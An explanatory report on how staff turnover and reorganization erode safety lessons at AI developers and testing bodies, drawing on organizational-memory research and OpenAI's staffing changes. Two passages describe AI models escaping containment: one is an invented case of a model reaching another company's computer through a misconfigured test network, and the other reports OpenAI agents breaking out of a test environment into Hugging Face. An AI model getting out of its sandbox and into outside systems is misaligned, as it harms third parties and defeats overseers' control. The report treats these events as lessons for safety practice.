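# How staff turnover and reorganization erase safety lessons at AI developers and regulators

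## What an organization's memory is and where its lessons are kept

Institutional memory, also called organizational memory, is what an organization knows from its own past and can use in present decisions. The idea comes from sociologists' work on collective memory, and management researchers began studying it seriously around 1991. It matters to AI safety because much of the field's practical hope depends on learning from failures. A developer deploys a system, watches what goes wrong, corrects it, and builds the correction into the next system.

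In early 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argued that if AI improves continuously, without a sudden leap, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. The company calls this iterative deployment. It later gave its own account of an example in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). During limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, staff saw failures that the existing pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access.

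Critics doubt that the loop is a safe way to learn. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, said the company's argument tips it towards releasing models unless somebody has incontrovertible proof of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit research group, objected in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* that if superintelligence might cause human extinction, which would leave nobody to apply the lesson, developers should wait until they know how to build it without that result.

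Even if the critics are wrong and every failure is survivable, OpenAI's argument holds only if each correction stays in force for every later system. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer keeps 90% of its corrections from one generation of models to the next. After five generations, only 59% of the original corrections would remain, unless staff relearned the missing ones, presumably through new failures. Researchers have measured the actual rate of loss in several industries. They call it the depreciation rate, the share of an organization's knowledge that disappears in a month or a year if nothing renews it.

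This report covers the safety teams inside AI developers and two government bodies that test advanced models: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the UK AI Security Institute. All of them go through turnover, in which staff leave and others replace them, and reorganization, in which teams, reporting lines, names or mandates change whether or not anyone leaves.

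### Acquisition, retention and retrieval

The standard account of organizational memory is James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson's *Organizational Memory*, published in the *Academy of Management Review* in 1991. More than 300 articles had cited it by the time *What have scholars retrieved from Walsh and Ungson (1991)?* (Anderson and Sun, 2010) examined what later writers took from it. Walsh and Ungson described memory as acquisition, retention and retrieval. Members of an organization interpret a past decision and its consequences, the organization retains that interpretation, and someone later draws on it to make another decision, either deliberately or out of habit.

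*A Literature Review on Organizational Memory from 1991 to 2021* (Florescu and Ispas, 2022) lists six storage bins for an organization's memory, five inside the organization and one outside. Individuals hold recollections and beliefs. Culture consists of shared stories, language and ways of seeing a problem. "Transformations" are the procedures and rules by which the organization does its work. Structure consists of roles and the knowledge of who decides what that comes with them. Ecology is the physical workplace. External archives, the bin outside the organization, include former employees, partners, consultants and even competitors.

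In *Considering an Organization's Memory*, Ackerman and Halverson noted that this list has no place for an organization's own files and databases, which they assumed was an oversight, and that Walsh and Ungson cited no empirical studies. Florescu and Ispas think the list's category for memory held outside the organization is too broad, since knowledge counts as memory only if the organization can get at it. They consider it almost impossible to retrieve a dismissed employee's knowledge when making a decision. That is a little strong, since former employees do sometimes answer questions, but no organization can rely on them to. With files and software added, the stores that matter for a safety lesson are people, routines, roles and structure, culture, tools and tests, and records inside and outside the organization.

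Ackerman and Halverson's evidence came from 18 months at a telephone hotline that answered employees' questions about benefits at a Silicon Valley company. At the start of one call, an agent used three software systems, the telephone system and a piece of scrap paper. She relied on many small memories rather than a single one, and her mental work lay largely in knowing which to use. An organization can therefore keep all its records and still be unable to use them if the person who knew where to look has left.

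*How do organizations remember?* (Fiedler and Welpe, 2010) reports one of the first quantitative tests, a survey of 122 people at multi-unit firms in German-speaking Europe. Standardized procedures were associated with better organizational memory, and the statistical link ran entirely through codification, which means writing knowledge down and storing it where others can find it. The survey shows only association and did not follow firms through a wave of departures, but it suggests that standard procedures do little for memory unless somebody also writes down what the firm has learned.

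### Tacit knowledge, routines and transactive memory

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down, and often cannot fully write down. An engineer who has watched hundreds of test runs may sense from a log that a model is doing something odd, but be unable to state a rule for it. According to the Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry for *institutional memory*, the phrase usually refers to such informal, unrecorded knowledge, especially the stories that explain why the organization does things as it does. Levitt and March (1988) observed in *Organizational Learning* that craft-based organizations rely on tacit knowledge more than bureaucracies do, and that organizations facing complex uncertainty rely on informal shared understandings. Both descriptions seem to fit a young field like AI safety.

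A routine is a repeated procedure that can preserve a lesson after the people who created it have left. Levitt and March see routines as the main way organizations learn. People draw an inference from what happened and build it into a rule, a form or a habit. Suppose a developer requires two signatures before releasing any model to customers. A newcomer can follow the rule correctly in her first week without ever hearing about the release that prompted it. This is why routines survive turnover, but it is also their weakness, because they pass on what Levitt and March call "the lessons, but not the history".

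Transactive memory is a group's shared knowledge of who knows what. A researcher may not know whether a set of test questions has leaked into a model's training data, but she knows which colleague checked last month. Lewis and Herndon (2011), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, consider this definition incomplete because members must also know different things and routinely pass questions and answers to one another. They review a 1995 laboratory study in which groups assembled electronics. Members who had trained together remembered the task better and performed better than those who had trained separately.

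The same review covers a 2007 experiment in which groups that had built up a transactive memory lost one member and gained another. They tended to keep dividing the work as before, and their performance suffered. When the experimenters coached such groups to reflect on what the group now knew, the groups outperformed those whose membership had never changed. The groups were small and worked on an assembly task, and replacing one member in a laboratory is less disruptive than a year of departures. But the problem was mostly in how members exchanged knowledge, which no archive would have fixed.

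### One lesson in five places

An invented case shows what each store keeps. An AI developer wants to know how well a new model can break into computers. The test environment is supposed to let the model reach only twelve practice machines. An engineer copies the network settings from an older test, including a rule that lets software updates through. The model reaches another company's computer through the connection this rule allows.

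Someone had checked the boundary beforehand, but from the host machine, where the update rule did not apply. The outside world could be reached from inside the container, the walled-off space in which the model ran. The team stops the run, spends a week finding the cause, and draws the lesson that before every run someone should try to reach the outside world from inside the container, because a check from the host does not test the route the model would take. A lesson is a finding from a past failure about what went wrong and what to do differently, together with the reason for it.

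The engineer knows the most. She remembers the cause, the two wrong theories the team spent three days on, and that the same update rule is in other templates nobody has cleaned up. The organization can use this knowledge only while she works there and somebody thinks to ask her. Her memory may also become less accurate. Levitt and March note that people are poor historians, too ready to attribute an effect to whatever was close to it. In time she may remember the copied settings vividly but hardly recall the check from the wrong machine.

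Suppose a team responds to an incident by adding a line to its launch checklist: "Confirm isolation from inside the container." The line works even when nobody remembers the incident, but it doesn't include the reason for checking from inside. Two years later, the inside check takes twenty minutes and a check from the host takes one. A new colleague who sees no difference between them changes the line to save time, which is sensible given what he can see.

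The team also writes an automated test that tries to contact a list of outside addresses before each launch and blocks the launch if any of them replies. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Technology Is Not Enough* recommends embedding knowledge in work processes or in the product itself, so that employees don't have to remember it. The test is more reliable than the checklist, but it covers only the routes its author thought of. When a later environment gives the model a browsing tool that runs on a separate machine, the test passes even though the boundary is open. An engineer who knew the reason for the test would have seen that it needed extending, but the code lists only the addresses and doesn't explain why they are checked.

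Management then mandates that no such run may start without the containment team's approval, which makes raising the question part of somebody's job. Levitt and March remark that organizational structures create advocates for routines, sometimes zealous ones, and a safety rule probably needs some. But the mandate establishes only who may refuse a run, so a new head of the team inherits that power without learning from it what to look for.

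The last place is a published report, which gives the fullest written account and lets competitors and governments read the cause and the reason too. It omits details that would help an attacker, and perhaps those that could create legal trouble. Levitt and March warn that after rare and serious events, disputes over responsibility and liability confuse the inferences people draw. An engineer who is starting a run also has no particular reason to open a two-year-old report.

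So the reason for the rule survives in the engineer's memory and in the report, while the checklist, the test and the approval, which directly affect a launch, work without it. Of the ordinary documents, a safety case comes closest to linking that reason to launch decisions. It is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and a good one would explain why the boundary check is designed as it is. It helps only if someone rereads it when the environment changes.

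### What a resignation removes and what a merger breaks

The engineer's resignation would damage different stores of the organization's memory than a reorganization that kept all the staff but merged the containment team into a larger evaluation group.

| Where the lesson sits | The engineer resigns | The team merges and everyone stays |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer | Lost, apart from what she told others | Still employed, perhaps on work unrelated to testing |
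| The checklist | Still in use, with one person fewer to explain it | Lost if the merged group adopts the other team's launch procedure |
| The automated test | Runs until it needs repair | May have no owner, or may not cover the other team's environments |
| The mandate | Unaffected | Lapses unless somebody writes it into the new group's duties |
| The published report | Unaffected | Unaffected, though its named contact team no longer exists |

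Levitt and March's account of retrieval explains the last column. They write that routines develop around organizational responsibilities and are easier to find through regular channels than outside them. A merger changes those channels, which can make the routines harder to find. Fiedler and Welpe cite a case study in which changes in a company's organizational form coincided with changes in the contents of its memory. Counting resignations would therefore miss much of the damage when a developer dissolves or merges a safety team, as has happened several times since 2023.

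Reorganization can also bring a lesson back. Groups that are out of favour often preserve their own version of events, and Levitt and March note that these dissenting memories gain influence when power shifts. Not every loss is harmful. Levitt and March also describe the competency trap, in which good results with an inferior procedure keep an organization from practising a better one, and a merger may remove the inferior procedure. But somebody has to know what a rule was for to judge whether it is still needed.

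### Four states that look alike from outside

Two years later, another model gets out of a test at the same developer. An outside observer sees the same failure twice and concludes that the company forgot. The observer may be right that this is organizational forgetting, the loss over time of knowledge that an organization once had and used, but three other histories would look the same from outside.

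The company may never have learned the lesson. Perhaps the team blamed the copied settings, corrected that one file, and did not notice that the check had come from the wrong machine. The lessons of past events are seldom obvious, and Levitt and March observe that supporters of a policy tend to blame its failure on a lack of vigor in pursuing it. Groups can also disagree for years about what happened, and an organization can hardly have lost the lesson of a past it has not agreed on. Fortune reported that Brundage accused OpenAI of rewriting its own safety history in the 2025 post.

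A company can learn a safety lesson and then lose it when an engineer leaves, a colleague edits the checklist, and somebody deletes a test that keeps failing for no visible reason.

Records can also survive without anyone using them. Suppose the report is still on the server and the checklist is intact, but the second test takes place in a different office, under a team that has never run one before. Levitt and March found that people most easily recall routines that are recent, frequently used and close at hand, and a precaution against a rare accident may be none of these. Better record-keeping would not have helped in this case.

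Finally, the person in charge may have known the rule and the reason for it, but skipped the check because the release was due on Friday. That is a failure of incentives or authority, not of the company's memory. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, because a rule is easier to override when people have forgotten the reason for it. A manager told only that the checklist requires twenty more minutes will weigh the delay differently from one told that last time the model got into another company's computer.

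## How quickly organizations forget, and how much of it turnover explains

Economists estimate how much an organization has forgotten from its output, because lost lessons can't be counted directly. A shipyard usually builds faster as it gains experience. If it later builds more slowly than that experience would predict, the shortfall is a rough measure of how much of the experience has been lost. Researchers have applied this method to ships, aircraft, ambulances, pizza shops and car parts, and their estimates differ enormously. Even for the same group of shipyards, one estimate is that an organization keeps 3% of what it knew after a year without work, and another is that it may keep all of it.

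### The Liberty ship estimate

Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple published the first of these estimates in 1990, in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*. They used data from 13 of the 16 American yards that built the Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel produced in large numbers during the Second World War. The case suits the question because the yards built nearly the same ship over and over.

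Earlier studies of learning had treated experience as a running total. A yard that had built 100 ships had 100 ships' worth of experience, whether it launched the last of them yesterday or two years ago. Argote, Beckman and Epple let the total shrink. In their model, a yard's monthly output depends on its labour, its capital and a stock of knowledge, K, which changes from month to month as follows:

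K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

K(t) is the stock of knowledge at the end of month t, and K(t−1) is the stock one month earlier. The yard's output during the month, q(t), stands for the experience it gained, assuming that people learn by building. λ (lambda) is the share of the old stock that survives the month. If λ is 1, no knowledge is lost, and K is everything the yard has ever built. The depreciation rate is 1 − λ, so a λ of 0.9 means that a tenth of the old stock is lost each month.

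Nobody observes K directly, so the estimate of λ is the value at which the model best fits the yards' actual output, given their labour and capital. If early production does little to explain a yard's later output, the best-fitting λ falls below 1.

The estimated share of knowledge that a yard kept from one month to the next was 0.75, with an interval of about 0.65 to 0.85. At 0.75, a yard that stopped building for a year would restart with 3.2% of its knowledge (0.75¹² ≈ 0.032). The figure would be 14% at the upper end of the interval and less than 1% at the lower end.

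In the model, even a yard that never stops building can accumulate only so much experience. If output is the same every month, its stock of experience, K, stops growing once the monthly loss, (1 − λ)K, equals the monthly gain, q. K therefore settles at q/(1 − λ), which at λ = 0.75 is only four months of output, even after ten years of building ships.

When Argote, Beckman and Epple added hiring and separations (departures of any kind) to the model, turnover did not explain the loss, though they allowed that it might matter in other kinds of organization. The result is odd. If a yard loses a quarter of its knowledge every month, and the departure of the people who held it makes no measurable difference, then either the remaining workers are forgetting remarkably fast or something is wrong with the estimate.

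### Did the shipbuilders forget at all?

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, rebuilt the data from primary sources in the US National Archives. He found rates of forgetting far below earlier estimates and wrote that the rates "may well be zero".

The archival data allowed him to control for the mix of products at each yard. Suppose a yard moves some of its workers to an unfamiliar type of vessel in 1944, and its output per hour of labour drops. A model that treats all output as the same product will count the drop as lost knowledge, even though the workers can build a Liberty ship as well as before.

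He also tried other shapes for the learning curve, which may matter as much. The usual curve assumes that each doubling of experience raises output by the same percentage. If learning instead levels off, because there is only so much to learn about welding a standard hull, later output will fall short of that curve. A value of λ below 1 will fit the shortfall, since knowledge that is continually being lost also levels off. In monthly production figures, a yard that is forgetting can therefore look the same as one that has nothing left to learn.

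Thompson also examined how turnover relates to forgetting, but the main dispute is over whether the yards forgot much at all. The evidence that they learned is also less clear than it once seemed. Better figures for the yards' capital change the estimated rate of learning, and records of ship quality suggest that some of the productivity gains counted as learning came at the expense of quality.

Writers who cite Thompson report different rates of forgetting. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a Substack essay, quotes the economic complexity researcher César Hidalgo, who gives Thompson's rates as 3–6% a month, which would leave 48–69% of the knowledge after a year. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) cites the same paper for a yearly survival rate of 35%, a loss of about 8% a month. The figures may come from different versions of Thompson's model.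 All are far below 25% a month, and none rules out his conclusion that the true rate may be zero.

Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012) make a similar argument about aircraft production in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*. They contend that researchers without data from inside the factory leave out other causes of low productivity, and so can find large but spurious rates of forgetting. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem?*, they tested this by tracking production costs for two airliners, the MD-80 and the Lockheed L-1011, in the months around a labour strike. Costs rose slightly just before and after the strike, then soon returned to normal.

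If aircraft makers forgot at the original Liberty ship rate, a three-month strike would have wiped out more than half of their knowledge, and it is hard to believe that costs would barely have risen. But David and Brachet cite an estimate that about 60% of an aircraft manufacturer's experience survives a year. At that rate, a three-month stoppage would erase only 12%, which might well show up as a slight rise in costs. Supervisors and managers also took over on the production line during strikes, so part of the organization stayed in practice. Strikes are also weak evidence about the effect of resignations, because strikers return to their jobs.

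### Ambulance crews in Mississippi

A shipyard's hiring and departure records show how many people left, but not how much experience each had. David and Brachet could follow individual workers by studying ambulance runs to injured patients in Mississippi. They measured performance using detailed records from 2001 to 2005, and traced each paramedic's work history through records of about 613,000 runs going back to 1991.

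The researchers measure performance as the time between a crew receiving the alert and delivering the patient to hospital, which averages 36 minutes. Dispatchers send whichever unit is near and free, so a company cannot keep its best paramedics for the worst injuries, and experienced and inexperienced crews treat much the same mix of patients. The researchers also ran their individual-level model on the delay between the emergency call and the alert to the crew. Paramedics have no control over this delay and, as expected, the researchers found neither learning nor forgetting in it.

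They apply the shipyard equation to people, counting runs instead of ships and quarters instead of months. A paramedic who stays keeps a share λ of her past experience from one quarter to the next. After she leaves, the company may still benefit from what she knew, and a second parameter, γ (gamma), is the share of that benefit that survives each quarter. A third, μ (mu), allows a recruit's recent runs to count for more or less than a veteran's. Earlier researchers could not identify who had left, so they had to assume that λ and γ were equal, meaning that a company loses nothing extra when somebody resigns.

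The estimates were 0.771 for λ and 0.369 for γ. If a paramedic with 200 runs' worth of experience stays, about 154 runs' worth still counts a quarter later, and ordinary skill decay has removed the other 46. If she leaves, the company still benefits from only about 74, so her departure removes a further 80. As shares of her experience, decay removes 0.229 and departure another 0.402. David and Brachet are comparing these two shares when they call the turnover effect roughly twice as large.

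That ratio depends on the controls. When the model only compares each area with itself over time, the two effects are about equal, at 0.24 for decay and 0.26 for turnover. The difference grows as the researchers control for the type of injury, the patient and the scene. The estimate of μ is too imprecise to show whether recruits' recent runs count for less than veterans', so nearly all of the measured effect of turnover comes from losing what the departing paramedic had learned.

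David and Brachet also report that turnover accounts for 62% of organizational forgetting. They get this figure by assuming that a company replaces an average paramedic with somebody who has no experience, then dividing the loss between decay and turnover. Most paramedics do not leave in any given quarter, so an ambulance company could not necessarily prevent 62% of its forgetting by keeping all its staff.

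The study's estimates give a rough sense of how much full retention would help. In the regression that ignores who stayed and who left, a company keeps 69.9% of its experience from one quarter to the next. The paramedics who stay keep 77.1% of theirs. The company therefore loses about 30% a quarter and would still lose about 23% if nobody resigned, so turnover accounts for roughly one-fourth of the loss. This comparison is crude because the two figures come from different regressions, but it seems closer to what a manager would want to know.

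David and Brachet then tried the older method on their own data by adding hiring and separation rates to the model. Companies with higher turnover had slower runs, but this link nearly disappeared when they compared each area only with itself over time. They suggest that the link arose because small rural companies have both higher turnover and longer drives. Adding the rates to their full model did not change the estimates of λ and γ.

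A company's turnover rate is the same whether it loses a veteran or a recruit, although losing the veteran removes much more experience. David and Brachet conclude that studies relying on such rates may have understated the harm of turnover. The Liberty ship study's finding on hiring and separations is therefore weak evidence that turnover is harmless, even if the rest of the study is right.

Forgetting also modestly delayed patients' arrival at hospital. A paramedic with 50% more experience got a patient there about 40 seconds sooner, and each extra day since the paramedic's last injury call added about one second. The loss in performance depends on how much experience improved the work, as well as on how fast that experience fades.

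David and Brachet argue that rapid technological change should make departures less damaging, because it makes old experience obsolete whether or not the people who hold it stay. AI developers certainly face such change. Poor records worsen both turnover losses and individual forgetting, because the people who stay have nothing to refresh their memories with and newcomers have nothing to read. Ambulance companies may forget unusually quickly, since a company that must send the nearest crew has little chance to match its people to the task.

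### Corrections at car suppliers

A safety lesson is more like a repaired defect than a faster ambulance run. With both lessons and repairs, someone finds out why something failed and makes a change they hope will last. Agrawal and Muthulingam (2015), in *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?*, studied 2,732 initiatives to fix quality problems at 295 suppliers to a car manufacturer.

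Each year, the suppliers lost over 16% of the quality gains from ordinary production experience and about 13% of the gains from deliberate initiatives. They lost these gains much more slowly than the ambulance companies did. This may be because a quality initiative usually leaves something behind, such as a new fixture or an extra inspection, while a paramedic's sense of the quickest route may exist only in her head.

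Gains faded more slowly when suppliers had embedded the knowledge in technology than when it rested in routines or people. This supports choosing the automated test over the checklist line in the earlier invented case, at least for defects the equipment can catch. Agrawal told the Illinois News Bureau, his university's press office, that a firm should revisit an improvement on day 50 even if it was right on day one, because it will have got worse by day 100.

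Agrawal, Mukherjee and Muthulingam (2020), in *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Quality Knowledge Gained Through Spillover?*, followed 191 suppliers that made similar products for both a car manufacturer and a commercial vehicle manufacturer. When one customer helps a supplier fix a quality problem, the other customer may benefit too. They estimated yearly losses of 10.93% and 19.09% for these quality gains, one below and one above the earlier figures.

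In this study, routines lost knowledge faster than people did. This is some evidence against the common advice to write a lesson into a procedure so that it no longer depends on anyone's memory. The setting may explain part of the result, because a routine designed for one customer's parts may not fit the other's, whereas a person who understands the original problem can recognize it on a second production line. If so, routines may preserve a lesson well in the setting they were written for but work poorly in a new one. AI developers regularly need to apply lessons from one model or test environment to the next.

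### Whether failures teach lessons that last longer

Building ships, making car parts and running ambulances mostly gives organizations experience of things going right. Safety lessons come from failures, and some evidence suggests that organizations remember failures for longer. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, found that organizations launching satellites and other craft into orbit learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and that the knowledge they gained from failures depreciated more slowly.

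This is plausible because a failed launch is expensive and public, and the inquiry that follows leaves a record that few successes do. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, investigators went through 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*.

The statistical evidence that organizations learn from failure is less reliable than it looks. Researchers usually predict whether an attempt will fail from the running totals of earlier successes and failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* reports a test of this method on random data. Each simulated history had 1,000 events, all with a 1% chance of failure, so there was no learning to detect. The method still usually produced statistically significant evidence of learning.

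Part of the problem is arithmetic. Any run of successes between two failures necessarily ends in a failure, so within each run, failure appears to become more likely as successes accumulate. Because the overall failure rate is not rising, the regression must offset this false trend. It does so by estimating that each past failure lowered the risk, which looks like evidence that the organization learned from it.

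The article lists Madsen and Desai among the researchers who used this kind of model, but it does not rerun their data, so their result may still hold. The article also uses a different method to test whether one bad liver transplant outcome affects the next few operations, and it finds no direct evidence of learning from failure. In some versions of the analysis, a failure made another failure slightly more likely. Madsen and Desai's comparison of how long the two kinds of knowledge last presumably depends on the same running totals, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on it.

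There is also a selection problem, because most organizations can hide most of their failures, while a rocket maker cannot hide an explosion. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* quotes the management scholar Amy Edmondson, who asked executives how many of their organizations' failures deserved blame. They usually said 2–5%, then admitted that their organizations treated 70–90% as blameworthy. People who expect blame report fewer failures. If an AI test goes wrong and two engineers fix the problem within two days, there may be no inquiry.

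### What remains after one year and five

The table shows how much knowledge would remain at each rate if nothing renewed it.

| Estimate | Loss | Left after one year | Left after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, original estimate | 25% a month | 3.2% | practically nothing |
| Pizza franchises, cited by David and Brachet | 95% a year | 5% | practically nothing |
| Ambulance companies | 30.1% a quarter | 24% | 0.1% |
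| Liberty ships, Thompson's rate as cited by David and Brachet | 65% a year | 35% | 0.5% |
| Liberty ships, Thompson's rates as cited by Hidalgo | 3–6% a month | 48–69% | 2–16% |
| Aircraft manufacturer, cited by David and Brachet | 40% a year | 60% | 8% |
| Car suppliers, gains from production experience | 16% a year | 84% | 42% |
| Car suppliers, gains from deliberate initiatives | 13% a year | 87% | 50% |
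| Liberty ships, if Thompson's rate is zero | none | 100% | 100% |

The five-year column extrapolates the estimates well beyond their evidence, on the assumption that knowledge disappears at a constant rate. An organization might instead lose the most easily forgotten knowledge quickly and keep the rest for decades. The column still shows how much small differences in the annual loss rate matter. Even a loss of 13% a year removes half of the stock of knowledge in five years.

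The car suppliers' rates seem the most sensible starting point for a safety team, because they describe deliberate corrections. The original Liberty ship rate is the most famous, but it is probably the worst one to use.

### Why a safety lesson may fade at a different rate

Most of these studies followed people who practised regularly. The average Mississippi paramedic, for example, handled 18 injury runs a quarter. By contrast, the rule about checking isolation from inside the container might prevent an accident only once in several years. Staff may repeat the check at every launch, but they don't practise recalling the reason for it, which they need only when the test environment changes.

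In the equation, q(t) is then zero in almost every month, so the stock of knowledge only shrinks. If the developer needs the reason again after two years, 6% of the stock would remain at the ambulance companies' rate of forgetting and 76% at the rate for the suppliers' deliberate improvements. Nobody has measured which rate is closer to an AI developer's.

The production studies might overstate the loss. David and Brachet cite research showing that people lose speed sooner than accuracy, and that skills decay most in tasks with a fixed sequence of steps. Ambulance times and shipyard output largely measure speed. An engineer's judgement that a test log looks wrong may last longer than her ability to set up the test quickly. The estimates for large industries also combine several kinds of loss, including knowledge that new technology has made useless. For example, a developer that has abandoned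 a type of test environment loses nothing when its staff forget how to secure it.

A shipyard that forgets how to weld efficiently sees its labour hours rise within weeks, and its managers start asking why. But when an AI developer forgets to check a boundary, its launches go slightly faster, and there may be no sign of trouble until a model finds the gap. Until then, nobody has any reason to relearn the lesson.

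The equation also treats knowledge as a quantity that an organization has more or less of. That is reasonable for thousands of ambulance runs, where crews learn roughly as much from each run as from the last. But a particular safety rule can go from fully in force to gone in one afternoon, when someone edits a checklist. A depreciation rate can describe how quickly many such rules are lost on average, but it is of little use for any one of them, and a developer may have only a few dozen serious incidents to learn from.

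David and Brachet warn against applying their results to work that people produce jointly, as safety work usually is. But their objection to using turnover rates to count departures probably applies more strongly to rare lessons, which very few people will have learned first-hand. If only three of a developer's 300 employees remember why a rule exists, the developer can lose all three in a year with 1% turnover.

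## What is lost when safety staff leave AI developers

When an experienced safety researcher leaves, a developer loses her know-how and her knowledge of which colleague to ask about what. The people who stay can follow the rules she wrote, but they may not know the reasons for them. They may also have lost the only person with enough standing to make an executive answer an objection before a launch.

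### Know-how that nobody wrote down

The clearest evidence about lost know-how comes from nuclear weapons, which governments have strong reasons to document well. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers. The designers had elaborate computer simulations, but these all simplified the physics, so someone had to judge how far to trust them for a particular design. Designers learned to do this over years of working beside older colleagues and comparing predictions with the results of test explosions.

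MacKenzie and Spinardi also noted that later nuclear powers generally took longer than the US to build a first bomb, although these countries knew it could be done and some had information from the American project. They concluded that if designers stopped passing on their judgement, a later generation would have to reinvent part of the work, even if it had the documents.

The US had a version of this problem when it set out to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead that contains a classified material known as Fogbank. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that the agency responsible for the warheads no longer knew how to make Fogbank. It had kept few records of the process when it made the material in the 1980s, and almost all the staff with production expertise had retired or left. The trouble with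 Fogbank added $69 million to the cost and delayed the programme by at least a year.

According to a 2009 account in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, the revived process used cleaner ingredients than the old one, and the product came out wrong. Investigators found that the old ingredients had contained an impurity that the material needed. The original workers never knew this, so they could not have explained the fault. But one who had stayed might have insisted on buying and treating the ingredients exactly as before, which would have prevented it.

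AI developers are unlikely to repeat the Fogbank case exactly, because the US had made no Fogbank for many years, whereas a large developer tests models all the time, and people who work side by side pick up much of one another's know-how. Developers are probably more likely to lose know-how they rarely use, such as how to reconstruct what hundreds of AI agents did during an incident. OpenAI needed that know-how after its agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Tomek Korbak says he was OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators. OpenAI dismissed him on 1 October, less than three months after the break-in.

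### Who knows what

Colleagues can work around a missing expert if they know who else has the answer. In 2025, a former OpenAI employee told Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, that they could never tell what safety promises the company had made, whether it had kept them or who was working on them. That is one person's experience, but it suggests that resignations did not cause all the gaps in the staff's knowledge of who knew what.

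People usually ask the head of a team first, and OpenAI has often changed the head of its Preparedness work. The company set up the team in 2023 to track and reduce catastrophic risks, such as AI helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Its first head was Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor. In July 2024, OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning and did not announce the move. Fortune (2025) described safety as a related part of his new job.

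Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over that month and gave up the post about eight months later to become what he called an intern on a healthcare applications team. OpenAI told Obsolete that he had been closely involved in preparing the next version of the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling catastrophic risks, and would probably stay involved in some capacity. OpenAI had also spread the work across several teams and put governance under an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group. The committee's chair had been at OpenAI for five years, but its leadership rotates in one-year terms, which the company said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives.

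The post of Head of Preparedness then seems to have stood empty for about ten months. OpenAI advertised it in December 2025 with base pay of up to $555,000 and filled it in February 2026. *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* (Tang, 2026) identified the new head as Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic. He held the job for about five months. By August he was working on the implications of AI that improves itself, according to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (The Next Web, 2026). OpenAI denies having disbanded the team.

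All three men moved to other work inside OpenAI, so the company could still ask them questions, which makes these changes less harmful than resignations. But someone who wants to know why OpenAI set a risk threshold at a particular level must first find out who was in charge at the time, and for much of 2025 that may have been several people on different teams.

### The reasons behind the rules

Within three months in 2026, OpenAI lost two people who had helped make its safety rules. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told staff in early July that he was leaving. He had joined as a safety analyst in 2021 and become head in 2024, and his work covered model alignment and the tests for dangerous capabilities (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

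Heidecke's exit came with a reorganization that placed the safety teams under Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research. Most of the public explanation came from Mark Chen, the chief research officer. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes his memo to staff, in which he wrote that safety work was harder to coordinate than ever because OpenAI was training models faster and release cycles had become much shorter. Chen thanked Heidecke and said that safety work should shape models earlier and more directly.

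Saachi Jain, who had already led safety teams at OpenAI, replaced Heidecke on an interim basis, and by August the company was calling her its head of safety. Promoting from within probably preserved many of the reasons for past decisions that Heidecke knew.

David Robinson resigned around the start of October. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. The framework and the published reports remain. But such reports contain the results that staff agreed to publish, and presumably little about the tests they dropped, the wording they argued over or the warnings that turned out to be false. The next person to write one can work from the previous 12, but may copy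 a paragraph without knowing its purpose because only Robinson remembered it.

Robinson explained his resignation in an essay in *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He argued that learning by iterative deployment guarantees periodic failures, and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. He wanted safeguards closer to those in nuclear power and aviation. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he said AI companies should rely more on safety expertise from other fields and that, before building much more capable models, they need new science to ensure that models choose safely when nobody is watching. OpenAI replied that it ensures its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

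After three and a half years at OpenAI, Robinson wrote, he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). That remark bears directly on the company's memory, but most of his argument would stand even if OpenAI never forgot anything, because people can learn by trial and error only after something has gone wrong.

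Growth alone could explain this, so it doesn't prove that turnover is high. In a company that doubled its staff every year, only about 9% of employees would have been there for at least three and a half years, even if nobody had left (0.5 to the power of 3.5). Whatever the cause, very few people at OpenAI can remember first-hand why it adopted a rule in 2022.

### The standing to object

A junior employee who remembers a lesson can do little with it if nobody has to listen to them. People get influence partly from their position and partly from a record of having been right, and a successor inherits only the position. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry was at one time, before his reassignment, the only person in a safety role at OpenAI with any real power.

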